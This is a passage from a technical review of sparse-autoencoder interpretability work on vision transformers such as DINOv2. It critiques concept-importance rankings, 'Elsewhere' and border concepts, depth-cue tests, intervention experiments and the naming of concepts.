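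Fel and colleagues also report that the concepts important to each head often overlap very little. Their main evidence is a map made with UMAP, a method that places concepts with similar atoms close together on a plane. Important concepts for classification are spread across the map, while those for segmentation and depth occupy smaller regions. Little overlap is not very surprising, since two random lists of 100 concepts out of 32,000 would share only 0.3 concepts on average. Real heads should share more than that if they are scored on the same images, because a concept with a high mean code has an advantage in every ranking. The number of concepts shared by each pair of top-100 lists would therefore be informative, but they don't report it.

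### Why the top concepts for a task resemble one another

The 100 most important concepts for each head are more alike than randomly chosen concepts and occupy fewer dimensions. Fel and colleagues measured how much of the total squared length of each head's top 100 atoms lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For three atoms of equal length at right angles, each of three directions accounts for a third. If every pair of atoms instead had a cosine of 0.9, one direction would account for 93%. The shares for the top 100 fell off faster than those for random sets of atoms, especially for segmentation and depth. Fel and colleagues conclude that each task uses its own low-dimensional "functional subspace".

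Selection alone would produce some of this similarity, because atoms that point towards the head's rows rank higher, and atoms that point in the same direction resemble one another. Two atoms that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same row, and are otherwise unrelated, have an average cosine of 0.25 with each other, about six times the typical 0.04 for random directions. The effect is stronger for a head with few independent rows, which may be why segmentation and depth have the steepest decline.

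Random sets of atoms do not control for this, because they were not selected for alignment with anything. A better control would be the top 100 concepts for a head with random weights and the same rank as the real one. If those concepts were just as similar to one another, the result would be little evidence of how DINOv2 organises its features.

Fel and colleagues also plotted the 500 most important concepts for each head along the two directions in which they vary most. The classification concepts were scattered, the segmentation concepts formed an arc, and the depth concepts fell into two groups. A random set of 500 concepts had no visible structure. The researchers suggest that the two depth groups may reflect different families of depth cues, although they describe three families.

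Another possible reason for the two groups is that one raises the estimated distance and the other lowers it. A head that mostly distinguishes near from far would need opposite atoms, like those for white and black shirts, and ranking by absolute size would rank both kinds highly. Colouring each point by whether its concept favours near or far intervals would test this.

### Concepts that fire everywhere except on the object

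Many other ImageNet classes have a concept like the rabbit one, which fires everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. In the paper's examples, an Elsewhere concept is among the top three concepts for the classes rabbit, fox and cat.

It is unclear how common these concepts are. In a November 2025 blog post, Fel and colleagues write that two dominant concepts tend to emerge for each ImageNet class, one on the object and one everywhere else. Neither the post nor the paper gives the number of classes for which this is true. The three published examples are all furry mammals, which usually stand out from their surroundings. ImageNet also has classes such as "lakeside", where the object fills most of the picture and leaves little area outside it.

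On a heatmap, such a concept looks like background. To find out what drives it, Fel and colleagues applied RISE, this time to regions of the image instead of codes:

1. Hide random parts of the picture.
2. Run DINOv2 and the SAE on what is left, and record how active the concept is.
3. Repeat this with other random masks, using 8,000 passes through the model for each explanation.
4. For each region, average the concept's activity over all the runs in which that region was visible.

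As a formula, the score of region i is

Γᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1]

where x is the image, m is the random mask, f gives the concept's activity and mᵢ = 1 means that region i is visible.

Suppose that a picture has four squares, one with a rabbit and three with grass, and that each mask hides each square with a probability of one half. An Elsewhere concept has a code of 1 on all three grass squares whenever the rabbit is visible, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary grass concept has a code of 1 on each visible grass square, with or without the rabbit. If f adds up the codes of all four squares, the results are:

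| Square | Elsewhere: code in the full picture | Elsewhere: RISE score | Grass: code in the full picture | Grass: RISE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Each grass square | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The two concepts have identical heatmaps, but RISE gives its highest score to the rabbit for one and to the grass for the other. A heatmap shows where a concept fires, while a RISE map shows which parts of the image make it fire. The two maps can differ because attention moves information between patches.

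Fel and colleagues found that the animal was consistently the most important region for the Elsewhere concepts. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if half of the masks leave a region visible, its score is an average over about 4,000 runs, and random error would be around 1% of the concept's range. The test is causal, since they changed the image and measured the effect on the concept, and it rules out the possibility that these concepts are simple background detectors.

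However, the test does not compare Elsewhere concepts with other concepts. Hiding a rabbit may change many of the codes on the surrounding grass, including those of ordinary background concepts. Measuring those concepts under the same masks would show how unusual the Elsewhere concepts' dependence on the object is. The paper says Elsewhere concepts vanish entirely when the object is removed, but it does not report how far their activity falls.

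A masked region also looks unlike anything in a normal photograph, so filling the gap with realistic grass would be a cleaner way to remove the rabbit. Replacing the rabbit with a cat would show whether the concept depends on rabbits in particular or on any prominent object.

A larger survey would be feasible, because each pass through the model and the SAE produces the codes of all 32,000 concepts, so the same 8,000 passes can provide a RISE map for every concept active in a picture. One picture for each of the 1,000 classes would take 8 million passes, about as many as six runs through ImageNet. Such a survey could count how many classes have an Elsewhere concept near the top of their ranking.

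### Learned negation or spread-out evidence

Fel and colleagues interpret an Elsewhere concept as a logical statement about a token, "not the object, but the object exists", and call this learned negation. The RISE test supports the second half of the statement. The first half is based on the fact that the concept does not activate on the object, which could have a simpler explanation than learned negation.

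Attention may spread the information that a picture contains a rabbit to every patch, including those on the rabbit. The SAE's limit on active codes could then hide this information in the codes for the rabbit patches. Suppose each patch's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the picture contains a rabbit, and the second is 1 if the patch shows the rabbit. Grass patches in a rabbit picture are then (1, 0), rabbit patches are (1, 1), and all patches in a picture without a rabbit are (0, 0).

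If the SAE can use only one atom per token, the atoms (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) reconstruct all these patches perfectly. On grass patches, the first atom scores 1 and the second 0.71, so only the first is active. On rabbit patches, the first still scores 1 but the second scores 1.41, so only the second is active. The first atom therefore fires everywhere except on the rabbit, and stops firing when the rabbit is gone. It behaves like an Elsewhere concept, although the activations contain no negation and their first number is the same in every patch.

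The dictionary allows about eight active codes per token, so two related atoms could be active together. But a rabbit patch also needs codes for ears, fur, colour and lighting, which could easily leave no room for a general "rabbit in the picture" atom. Taking the dot product of the Elsewhere atom with the activations would test this without the encoder. If the result is as high on the rabbit as on the grass, the sparsity limit explains why the concept's code is missing on the rabbit. If it is high on the grass and near zero on the rabbit, the model itself represents the two differently. Fel and colleagues show only where the concept's codes are active, and those maps look the same in both cases.

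Even if the model does represent a negation, it doesn't help with classification. The patch half of the classification head averages all 256 patches, and the concept adds nothing to the score from patches where it is inactive. If a concept with a positive alignment also fired on the rabbit, the rabbit score would be slightly higher. The useful information for classification is that a rabbit is present. Distinguishing patches on the rabbit from those off it would be more useful for segmentation, which labels each patch separately.

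Averaging over patches also helps explain why these concepts rank so high. Suppose a rabbit covers 40 patches and its surroundings cover 216. A concept with a code of 2 on each rabbit patch has a mean of 0.31, while an Elsewhere concept with a code of 0.4 on each surrounding patch has a mean of 0.34. If their alignments are equal, the Elsewhere concept ranks higher, even though it is five times weaker on each patch where it is active.

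Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading evidence across an image makes classification more robust, for example when something blocks the view of the object, but they don't test this. The classifier's averaging cannot explain why DINOv2 developed such features, because the backbone is already frozen when the head is trained. The original training is a more likely source, since a model that has to predict the content of hidden patches benefits if the visible patches carry information about the rest of the image. The base model wasn't trained on this task itself, but it learned to reproduce the outputs of a larger model that was.

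In a figure caption in the conference paper, Fel and colleagues call the masking result "suggestive" of conditional negation and mention "distributed off-object evidence" as another interpretation. In the abstract of the revised preprint, they state that Elsewhere concepts implement "learned negations". The evidence is the same in both versions, and the caption describes it more accurately. In both, they also call the pattern a fundamental strategy of vision transformers, a much broader claim than a few classes in one model can support.

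### Border concepts for segmentation

Fel and colleagues found that the 50 concepts most important to the segmentation head fire in narrow bands along the edges of objects. Some follow the ears of animals, others the sides of towers or the spines of sea urchins. These concepts lie close together on the UMAP map, and Fel and colleagues infer that a region of DINOv2's activation space is dedicated to object boundaries.

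Fel and colleagues are inconsistent about how many of the 50 are border concepts. In the main text of both versions, they write that all 50 are, but in the caption under the conference paper's examples, they write "most". They make a stronger claim in the abstracts on the conference website and in the conference paper, where they write that segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors. They dropped that word from the revised preprint.

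The segmentation head as a whole cannot rely "exclusively" on border concepts. It scores each patch from that patch's own activation, and border concepts have a code of zero in the middle of a wall or a stretch of sky. If the head used only border concepts, it would give all such patches the same scores and therefore the same label. DINOv2-B's linear head could not reach its ADE20K score if walls, floors and sky all received one label, so it must use concepts outside the top 50 for much of its labelling. The top 50 are less than 0.2% of the dictionary, and the paper does not report their share of the total importance.

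The finding is based on inspected examples, and the coarse grid makes borders easy to find. An object covering 6 by 6 patches has 20 of its 36 patches on the edge, and one covering 4 by 4 has 12 of 16. A concept for a small part such as an ear will nearly always lie on the edge of the animal, so "ear" and "border of an animal" may describe the same map equally well.

ADE20K includes hand-drawn outlines, so the claim is easy to test. One could calculate the share of each concept's activity that falls on patches that an outline crosses. If outlines cross 40% of all patches, a concept unrelated to borders should score about 40%. Comparing the top 50 concepts for segmentation with the top 50 for classification and with 50 random concepts would show whether the focus on borders is specific to segmentation. Without this comparison, the high proportion could partly reflect how common edge patches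 are.

It would also help to test the concepts on ADE20K images, which mostly show rooms, streets and landscapes with many adjoining surfaces. Sea urchins are an ImageNet class, which suggests that at least some of the published examples come from ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture. A concept that follows the outline of a single animal may behave differently at the boundary between a wall and a floor.

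There is no masking test for border concepts like the one for Elsewhere concepts, so it is unknown whether a border concept responds to the edge itself, the object on one side, or the contrast between the two sides. This is worth checking because the Elsewhere result showed that where a concept fires does not always show what causes it to fire.

### Depth cues in single pictures

A single photograph contains no direct measurement of distance, but it has indirect signs that psychologists call monocular depth cues. Parallel lines appear to converge as they recede, shading and shadows reveal shape, and texture looks finer further away. Fel and colleagues asked which of these cues drive the concepts that matter most to the depth head. They altered images in five ways and measured how the activity of each concept changed:

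| Change to the image | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Local median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | Suppress shadows |
| Blur of the whole image | Remove fine detail |
| High-pass filter, which removes gradual changes in brightness | Emphasise geometric patterns |
| Soft edge enhancement | Keep the contours |
| Geometric warping | Distort perspective |

Each concept then has a profile of five numbers, one for each change. A UMAP plot of these profiles contained three clusters, which the researchers named after looking at both the profiles and typical images:

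| Family | Typical content | Sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | Vanishing lines and converging structures | Warping and the high-pass filter |
| Shadow | Soft changes in lighting and cast shadows | Mainly the median blur |
| Local frequency | Transitions between detailed and smooth areas | Both kinds of blur |

Many concepts do not fit neatly into one family, and Fel and colleagues give different accounts of how many. In the main text of the conference paper, they write that "some" concepts mix cues, but in its appendix they write "many". In the blog post, they write that "most" have mixed sensitivity and that a subset is strongly selective. If "most" is correct, the three families describe the clearest cases rather than the whole set. The revised preprint includes full results for the top 100 depth concepts, so readers could choose a cut-off and count the selective ones.

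The researchers changed the images and measured the response, which gives stronger evidence than inspecting examples alone. The names of the families are less certain because none of the five changes isolates a single cue. Blurring removes thin perspective lines as well as texture, and warping changes object shapes as well as perspective.

The shadow family is the hardest to accept. Fel and colleagues describe its concepts as mainly sensitive to a median blur, but a median blur with a small window removes specks and fine texture and leaves broad, soft shadows almost intact. One would expect shadow concepts to respond strongly to a high-pass filter, which removes the gradual changes in brightness that soft shadows produce. The blur's window may have been large enough to remove shadows, but the paper does not give its size. Computer-generated scenes would allow a direct test, because one can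 switch off the shadows without changing anything else.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with concepts unrelated to depth. Any concept for fine texture will respond to blurring, and any concept for straight lines may respond to warping. If 100 random concepts formed the same three clusters, the clusters would describe how visual features react to these five changes, not how DINOv2 estimates depth. UMAP can also exaggerate gaps between groups, so a follow-up analysis should use the original five-number profiles to confirm the number of clusters.

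Fel and colleagues note that the three families match cues known from research on human and animal vision. This is partly by design, because they chose the changes with those cues in mind. Other depth cues include one object partly covering another, the known size of objects, and height in the picture. None of the five changes targets these cues, so the experiment could not have identified them as separate families. Height in the picture is a likely cue in the indoor scenes of NYU Depth V2, where the floor at the bottom is usually close to the camera. The dictionary contains a concept for tokens at the bottom of the image, but Fel and colleagues do not report its rank for depth.

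These results don't show that the depth estimate depends on the cues. Altering the images reveals what activates a concept, and the importance score estimates how much that concept contributes to the head's output. Recording the head's depth estimates for the altered images would show whether changing the cues also changes the estimates. If warping strongly affected the projective concepts but hardly changed the estimated distances, those concepts would matter less than their rank suggests.

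### Concepts tied to one type of token

Fel and colleagues also examined whether concepts belong to particular kinds of token. They averaged each concept's code at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images and called the result the concept's footprint. To measure how concentrated a footprint is, they used its entropy,

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the concept's average activity at position t. (The paper doesn't specify the logarithm. The natural logarithm here gives these values.)

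| Where the concept is active, at equal strength | Entropy |
|---|---|
| One position, such as the cls token | 0 |
| The four registers | 1.39 |
| One column of 16 patches | 2.77 |
| All 261 positions | 5.56 |

Most concepts had high entropy, meaning that they had no preferred position across images. A high-entropy concept can still occupy only a small part of each image. For example, a concept for rabbit ears may fire on only three patches at a time, but because rabbits appear in different places, its footprint over many images can be nearly uniform.

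The low-entropy concepts fall into three groups: those that favour a part of the picture, such as the left side or the bottom; the single cls-only concept, which Fel and colleagues compare to an identity card; and the hundreds of register-only concepts. These counts are the most solid results in this part of the study because they cover the whole dictionary and do not depend on how anyone interprets the concepts.

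If the dictionary's atoms were divided among token types in proportion to the number of tokens, about 490 would belong to the registers and about 120 to the cls token. The "hundreds" of register concepts therefore roughly match the registers' share of the data. Atoms do not have to follow these proportions, since varied tokens need more of them, but the comparison suggests that the single cls concept needs more explanation than the register concepts do.

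Fel and colleagues interpret the register concepts by inspecting examples. Some of the selected concepts respond to lighting, motion blur, artistic style, or the bright patterns cast by light passing through water or glass. Others seem to respond to camera effects, such as wide-angle distortion or a shallow depth of field. None of them corresponds to an object or a region, and the paper concludes that the registers carry information about the scene as a whole.

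The published examples are a selection, and the paper does not report how many of the hundreds of register concepts have such a clear meaning. Some would be simple to test causally. For example, one could add artificial motion blur to sharp photographs and check whether the "motion blur" concept becomes more active as the blur increases, without responding the same way to a change in brightness. The depth experiment used a similar procedure, but Fel and colleagues do not report applying it to the register concepts.

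Even if a concept fires only on registers, patch tokens may encode the same information through other atoms. They may encode blur, for example, through concepts for soft edges or smeared fur. This matters because the three heads do not receive the registers. Comparing a linear model trained to detect blur from patch tokens alone with one trained on the registers would show whether the registers contain information that the heads cannot get elsewhere.

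The conference paper has the analysis of register concepts in its appendix. Fel and colleagues moved it into the main text of the revised preprint, and their conclusion lists register concepts directly after the findings for classification, segmentation and depth. Unlike those findings, the register result describes where the SAE detects certain patterns, which were found without using a task head.

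## Testing importance by changing a concept

An importance score predicts how a head's output would change if a concept were missing. Researchers can test that prediction by removing the concept from the activations and running the rest of the model, an experiment called an intervention. An intervention changes only the activations, whereas the masking that Fel and colleagues used on the Elsewhere concepts changes regions of the image.

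### The procedure, step by step

Take the token from the earlier examples, a = (3, 1.6, 1.3), and delete concept 2 from it.

1. Run the model up to the layer that the dictionary describes, and encode the token. The codes are z = (3, 2, 0, 0).
2. Decode them and record the reconstruction error. The reconstruction is (3, 1.2, 1.6), so the error is (0, 0.4, −0.3).
3. Change one code, to zero or to any other value. Deleting concept 2 gives z′ = (3, 0, 0, 0).
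4. Decode the new codes, which gives (3, 0, 0).
5. Add the error back. The edited token is a′ = (3, 0.4, −0.3).
6. Run any remaining layers and the head on a′, and compare the output with the original.

Steps 2 to 5 reduce to one formula, in which k is the edited concept:

a′ = a + (z′ₖ − zₖ)Dₖ

Adding the error back keeps what the dictionary failed to capture. Suppose the head has the weights (0.5, −1, 1). The original token scores 1.2 and the edited one 0.8, so deleting the concept lowers the score by 0.4. Without step 5, the head would receive (3, 0, 0) and give 1.5. The score would rise by 0.3 because dropping the error adds 0.7, which hides the 0.4 drop from deleting the concept.

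### Why a linear head always passes

At the layer that the head reads, only the head comes after the edit, so the score of output j changes by

(z′ₖ − zₖ)(Dₖ · Wⱼ)

Deleting a concept from a token lowers the score by the code times the alignment. In the example, the code is 2 and the alignment is 0.2, so the score drops by 0.4. Deleting the concept from every token in a dataset lowers the average score by exactly the concept's contribution φ. Any dictionary would pass this test, even a list of random directions with invented codes, because step 5 makes up for any error in the reconstruction. The test can therefore catch a programming mistake, but it gives no evidence about the concepts.

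Counting changed predictions is a little more informative. If an image scores 5.0 for "rabbit" and 4.7 for "fox", deleting a concept that contributes 0.4 to the rabbit score and nothing to the fox score changes the prediction to "fox". If the fox score were 4.5, the prediction would stay the same. An average contribution does not show how many images are close enough to a boundary for their prediction to change, though one can calculate this from the scores without deleting the concept.

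An intervention can reveal effects that a concept's alignment with the head misses when a nonlinear step follows the edit, such as another transformer layer or the step where the depth head converts scores into a distance. Suppose the next layer rescales every token to length one, a simplified version of the normalisation in real vision transformers. The token (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a head with weights (0, 1) scores it 0.8. A concept with the atom (1, 0) and a code of 3 has no alignment with this head, but deleting it before the rescaling leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1) and raises the score to 1.

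Through attention, an edit to a grass patch can also affect the cls token or a patch on the rabbit, so an edit's effect can depend on the layer. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressing SAE features helped separate properties that occur together in a dataset, such as a bird and its usual background, and reduce the effect of misleading words written in the image. The edits worked best in the middle layers, which a ranking made for the last layer does not cover.

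### Deleting sand, beds and cars from DINOv2

In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) edited patch activations from the 11th of the 12 layers in DINOv2's base model. They trained their SAE, which had 24,576 atoms and an L1 penalty, on 100 million of these activations from ImageNet images. After an edit, the tokens passed through the 12th layer and then a linear segmentation head.

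The head assigned one of 151 categories to each of the 256 patches. Its mean overlap with the true regions of ADE20K was 35.1%, well below the 47.3% that Oquab and colleagues report for a linear head on a model of the same size. Stevens and colleagues considered the head good enough for studying control.

To find a feature, a user selects patches in an image, for example all those showing sand. The software lists the features most active in those patches, with other images that activate them. The user can then raise or lower a feature's code. In the published examples, the edit applied to the whole image, not only the selected patches.

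| Suppressed feature | Change in the head's predictions |
|---|---|
| Sand | Former sand became "earth, ground" and "water" |
| Painting | The painting disappeared |
| Toilet | The toilet disappeared |
| Bed | Pillows became "pillow", and the bedspread became "table" |
| Car | All cars disappeared, and so did a van |

The experiment is useful because it shows that the feature's effect on the head extends to at least one other vehicle, the van. A person who had seen only the feature's strongest images might name it "car".

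The rest of each picture kept its labels. Stevens and colleagues take this as evidence that the features are "pseudo-orthogonal", meaning that one can change a feature without disturbing the others. If suppression means setting the code to zero, a simpler explanation is that patches where the feature was already inactive receive no edit and can change only through the attention in the last layer. The result would be stronger if the user had pushed the code below zero, which the software permits, because every patch would then have moved along the sand atom.

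A second set of edits used CLIP, with an SAE of the same size for its 11th layer and a linear classifier that identified 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. The classifier reads only the final cls token, so edits to the patches can affect it only through attention. Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changed the prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed it from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Removing the black necklace changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, and removing the red changed it from purple finch to field sparrow.

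These substitutions make sense to a birdwatcher, but they may not depend on the particular features edited. Similar species usually have the next-highest scores. If a picture scores 8 for tropical kingbird, 7 for gray kingbird and less than 4 for every other species, any edit that lowers the tropical kingbird score by a little over 1 and leaves the rest unchanged produces "gray kingbird". The results lack a comparison with an edit of the same size along a random direction, or along another feature that is active on the same patches.

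Results from other SAEs suggest that this control matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. In a test of causal editing, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. On synthetic data with known features, trained SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. An edit may therefore succeed even if the dictionary has missed most of the real features.

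Stevens and colleagues describe their demonstrations as qualitative. The documentation of their code, *Module contrib.semseg*, outlines a more systematic test, which automatically finds features for each ADE20K class, suppresses them, and records the accuracy for each class before and after. With matched random features added, this test would give an effect size for each concept that could be compared with its importance score.

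### Turning an edited activation back into a picture

A changed label shows that a feature matters to the head, but not what the feature represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues address this in *From Activation to Intervention* by decoding the edited activations into an image. Their method builds on an older idea described in Gytis Daujotas's forum post *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, which is to edit the features of an image embedding and generate a picture from the result to see whether it matches the feature's explanation.

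Gu and colleagues multiply one feature's code by a factor between 0 and 4 at the second-to-last layer of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. They edit only the patches that together hold 80% of the feature's activity, with a minimum of four. The tokens then pass through the last layer, and a separately trained decoder converts them into an image. Comparing the images for low and high factors shows what the feature controls.

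A feature's effect on the decoded image can differ from what activates it. One bird feature fired most strongly on pictures of pale tails, but those pictures also shared the tail's pose and prominence, and showed birds in flight. Raising the feature's code turned the tail bright white in the decoded images and left the other properties unchanged. Two other features fired on nearly the same images and regions, but one controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was.

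To measure whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and had it choose which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The two photographs were similar overall but differed strongly in that feature. They tested 1,000 features for each dataset and vision model, with five pairs of photographs per feature. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3 on two bird datasets (NABirds and CUB), a car dataset and ImageNet.

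| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongest images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongest images and edits | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Strongest and weakest images and edits | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Pictures of edits helped a little with birds and cars, but examples of images that do not activate the feature helped much more. On ImageNet, the edits made the answers worse. When SigLIP 2 is included, adding edits to the strongest and weakest images raised accuracy in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs per setting, each percentage has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the pattern across settings is more convincing than any single gain. The test may also undervalue the edits because it is about what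 activates a feature, which example images show directly, while edits show what the feature does.

A more direct comparison fed the decoded pictures back through the vision model and the SAE. If a feature's atom and its encoder refer to the same property, raising the code should produce a picture that activates the feature more. Activation changed in the intended direction in 64.4% of edits to single patch features. Some of the failures probably come from the image decoder and not from the concepts, but the failures still weaken the assumption that one can name a concept from its strongest images and then treat its importance score as the importance of the thing named.

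### A ranking that an intervention could have contradicted

The image decoder reads only patches, so Gu and colleagues could not edit a concept of the cls token directly. They looked for patch concepts that influence it through the last layer, which required an importance score for a nonlinear computation. For patch p and concept k, they multiplied the concept's code by its sensitivity, the rate at which the target cls concept changes as the patch moves along atom k. They then added up the absolute values over the selected patches:

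σₖ = Σₚ |zₚₖ (gₚ · Dₖ)|

where gₚ is the gradient of the target with respect to patch p. This is gradient × input again, but with a transformer layer in between, so nothing guarantees that it predicts the effect of an edit.

Ranking patch concepts by code times effect predicted fairly well how much steering them would change the target. Steering the top-ranked concepts changed it by 7.70 on average, against 0.23 for randomly chosen active concepts and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked. The top concepts received larger edits because their codes were larger, but relative to the size of the edit, their effect was still nearly ten times that of the random ones (1.94% against 0.20%). This is the best support for the ranking among the experiments described here, although it concerns DINOv3 and the target was another concept, not a task head's output.

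Ranking by sensitivity alone mostly selected concepts that were absent from the picture. Of the top 128 concepts, 96% were inactive on every selected patch.

The same patch concept, which Gu and colleagues identify as an Elsewhere concept, ranked highest for three different cls concepts. Its score for one of them was 79, more than three times that of the next concept. In this dictionary, which allows an average of 32 codes per token instead of 8, the concept is active on the bird, but more weakly than in the background, so a normalised map makes it look absent there. Its activity on the bird fits better with evidence spread over the whole picture than with a learned negation, although a single concept in DINOv3 does not establish whether the same is true of DINOv2.

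### Replacing a layer's computations with sparse parts

An edit shows that a change in one layer affects the output, but not how the layers in between carry the effect. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tried to make part of that path readable. A cross-layer transcoder uses sparse codes to imitate the MLPs, the small networks that transform each token after attention. It encodes each token just before the MLP, and predicts the MLP's output in layer j from the codes of that layer and all earlier ones:

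ŷⱼ = z₁V₁ⱼ + z₂V₂ⱼ + … + zⱼVⱼⱼ

Here zᵢ holds the codes from layer i, and the dictionary Vᵢⱼ converts them into part of layer j's output. An SAE describes the activations at one layer, whereas a transcoder approximates the computation that produces them.

Because the output is a sum of the layers' contributions, Chatzoudis and colleagues can calculate each layer's share of it. They take the dot product of a layer's contribution with the whole output and divide by the output's squared length. If three layers contribute (3, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the output is (4, 2) and the shares are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1. The negative share means the third layer's contribution partly cancels the other two.

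They trained transcoders for two versions of CLIP on three image collections. The average R² was between 0.85 and 0.95, with the largest errors in the middle layers. In the most demanding test, transcoder outputs replaced the MLP outputs in several consecutive layers, so errors in one layer carried over into the next. CLIP's accuracy at matching images to class names held up when the replacement was made in later layers, or for the cls token in all layers.

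For patch tokens, a layer's own codes received most of the credit for its output, while the cls token drew on many earlier layers. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of CLIP's 12 layers recovered the original accuracy, and removing the top layer alone caused a large loss, so the scores identified layers that CLIP needs.

The result is coarser than a ranking of concepts because each score covers thousands of codes in a layer, although one could divide it among them since the sum is linear. Each score also measures a share of the final activation, not of a class score. Attention is unchanged, so the transcoder explains only part of the path between a concept and the output. Kim, Kim and colleagues take a related approach in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. After analyzing 6,600 features across all layers of a vision transformer, they replace its computations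 with SAE features.

### Activations that no photograph would produce

Editing a concept can create activations unlike any that occurred in training. DINOv2 marks tokens at the bottom of the image with a position concept, so deleting that concept from the bottom row creates a combination that a photograph is unlikely to produce. If the output then changes, the concept may have been important, or the later layers may be responding erratically to an unfamiliar input.

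Gu and colleagues compared two ways to raise a cls concept, and their results show how misleading the response can be. One edit moves the patch activations along the gradient, the direction that raises the concept fastest. The other moves them along a combination of the 256 most relevant patch atoms. Both edits are the same size, measured as a share of the overall length of the patch activations.

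| Size of edit | Direction | Change in the target inside the model | Change after decoding and re-encoding the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gradient | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 1% | 256 atoms | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| 3% | Gradient | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 3% | 256 atoms | 99.8 | 33.9 |

Editing along the gradient gives much better control than editing along atoms, as measured by the model's internal response. But at 3%, the picture from the gradient edit breaks down, and the target concept ends up weaker than before the edit. Edits along atoms degrade less, perhaps because atoms fitted to real activations keep the edited tokens closer to real ones, but they still lose between two thirds and three quarters of their internal effect when they are turned into a picture. Small edits are therefore safer than large ones, and replacing a code with its value from another photograph is safer than setting it to zero.

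### Backups and concepts that belong together

Deletion can also understate a concept's importance, as it did for the two concepts in the earlier capped-sum example. Later layers may also compensate by strengthening what remains, as in the example where normalisation raised the surviving number from 0.8 to 1.

The sparsity limit creates another kind of backup. Encoding the edited token (3, 0.4, −0.3) again gives the codes (3, 0, 0.5, 0). Concept 3 missed the cut-off in the first encoding, so its content was in the reconstruction error, which step 5 added back. Deleting a "fur" concept might likewise leave behind a weaker fur concept that the sparsity limit had excluded from the active codes. To look for such backups, one can encode the tokens again at the edited layer and at later layers, and check which other concepts have become more active.

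Editing related concepts as a group is often the better remedy. The interpretability company Goodfire found that SAEs tend to split a continuous range of variation across many redundant features, which can be regrouped only through a separate analysis. Deleting one feature would therefore remove only a small part of the range. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, steering a few patch concepts barely changed the picture. Steering more than 32 affected the target more selectively than the gradient did, and the effect levelled off at about 128. If concepts are regions instead of directions, that further limits how far an edit along a single atom can go.

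When there are layers between the edit and the head, the effect of changing several concepts at once is no longer the sum of their separate effects. One has to decide which concepts to edit together and what to change them to. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* does this for a language model. To change a name in a sentence from Mary to Mike, it removes the features most typical of Mary, one after another, and adds those most typical of Mike. It then compares the effect on the model's predictions with that of a real activation from a sentence about Mike. A similar test for DINOv2 could use two pictures of the same scene, one with a rabbit and one without. Swapping their codes in order of importance until the outputs match would show how many concepts the edit has to include, and whether the ranking puts them in a sensible order.

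## Whether the concepts mean something to people

An SAE produces a numbered list of atoms without names such as "sand" or "yellow feathers". A person or a language model names each concept afterwards, usually by looking at images that activate it. The importance score does not depend on this step, so a concept can have an accurate score and a misleading name.

### How a concept gets its name

Researchers usually rank images by how strongly they activate a concept, keep the top five or ten, and lay a heatmap over each to mark the patches with the highest codes. Someone then looks for what the marked patches have in common. Programs can do the same on a large scale, for example by captioning the images and having a language model summarise the captions.

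The images in which a concept fires most strongly are a small and unusual sample of all those in which it fires. Suppose a concept has a code of 10 on tennis balls and 2 on other parts of tennis courts, and balls account for 1% of its firings. Almost anyone would call the concept "tennis ball", because the top ten images all show balls. But balls contribute only 0.1 to its average code of 2.08 per firing, so about 95% of its importance comes from patches that the name does not describe.

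In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) discuss the SAE concept that best matched the label "sports ball". The four images that activated it most strongly were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball. Automatically generated names can fit even worse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gave the name "asheville" to a CLIP concept for birds in flight against open sky.

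Heatmaps can also mislead. With Elsewhere concepts, for example, the marked patches show grass but the concept depends on a rabbit. Looking at the weakest images as well as the strongest helps, as it did in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

### Scores that need no human judges

Checking thousands of names by hand is slow, so many studies use automatic scores instead. The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues proposed in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measures how similar the images that activate a concept are to one another. In the form that Grandien and colleagues use, it is

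MS = Σ wᵢwⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢwⱼ

where the sums run over pairs of images, wᵢ is the concept's activity in image i on a scale from 0 to 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images according to a vision model. Suppose that three images have activities of 1, 1 and 0.5. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 with the third. The score is (0.9 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.6.

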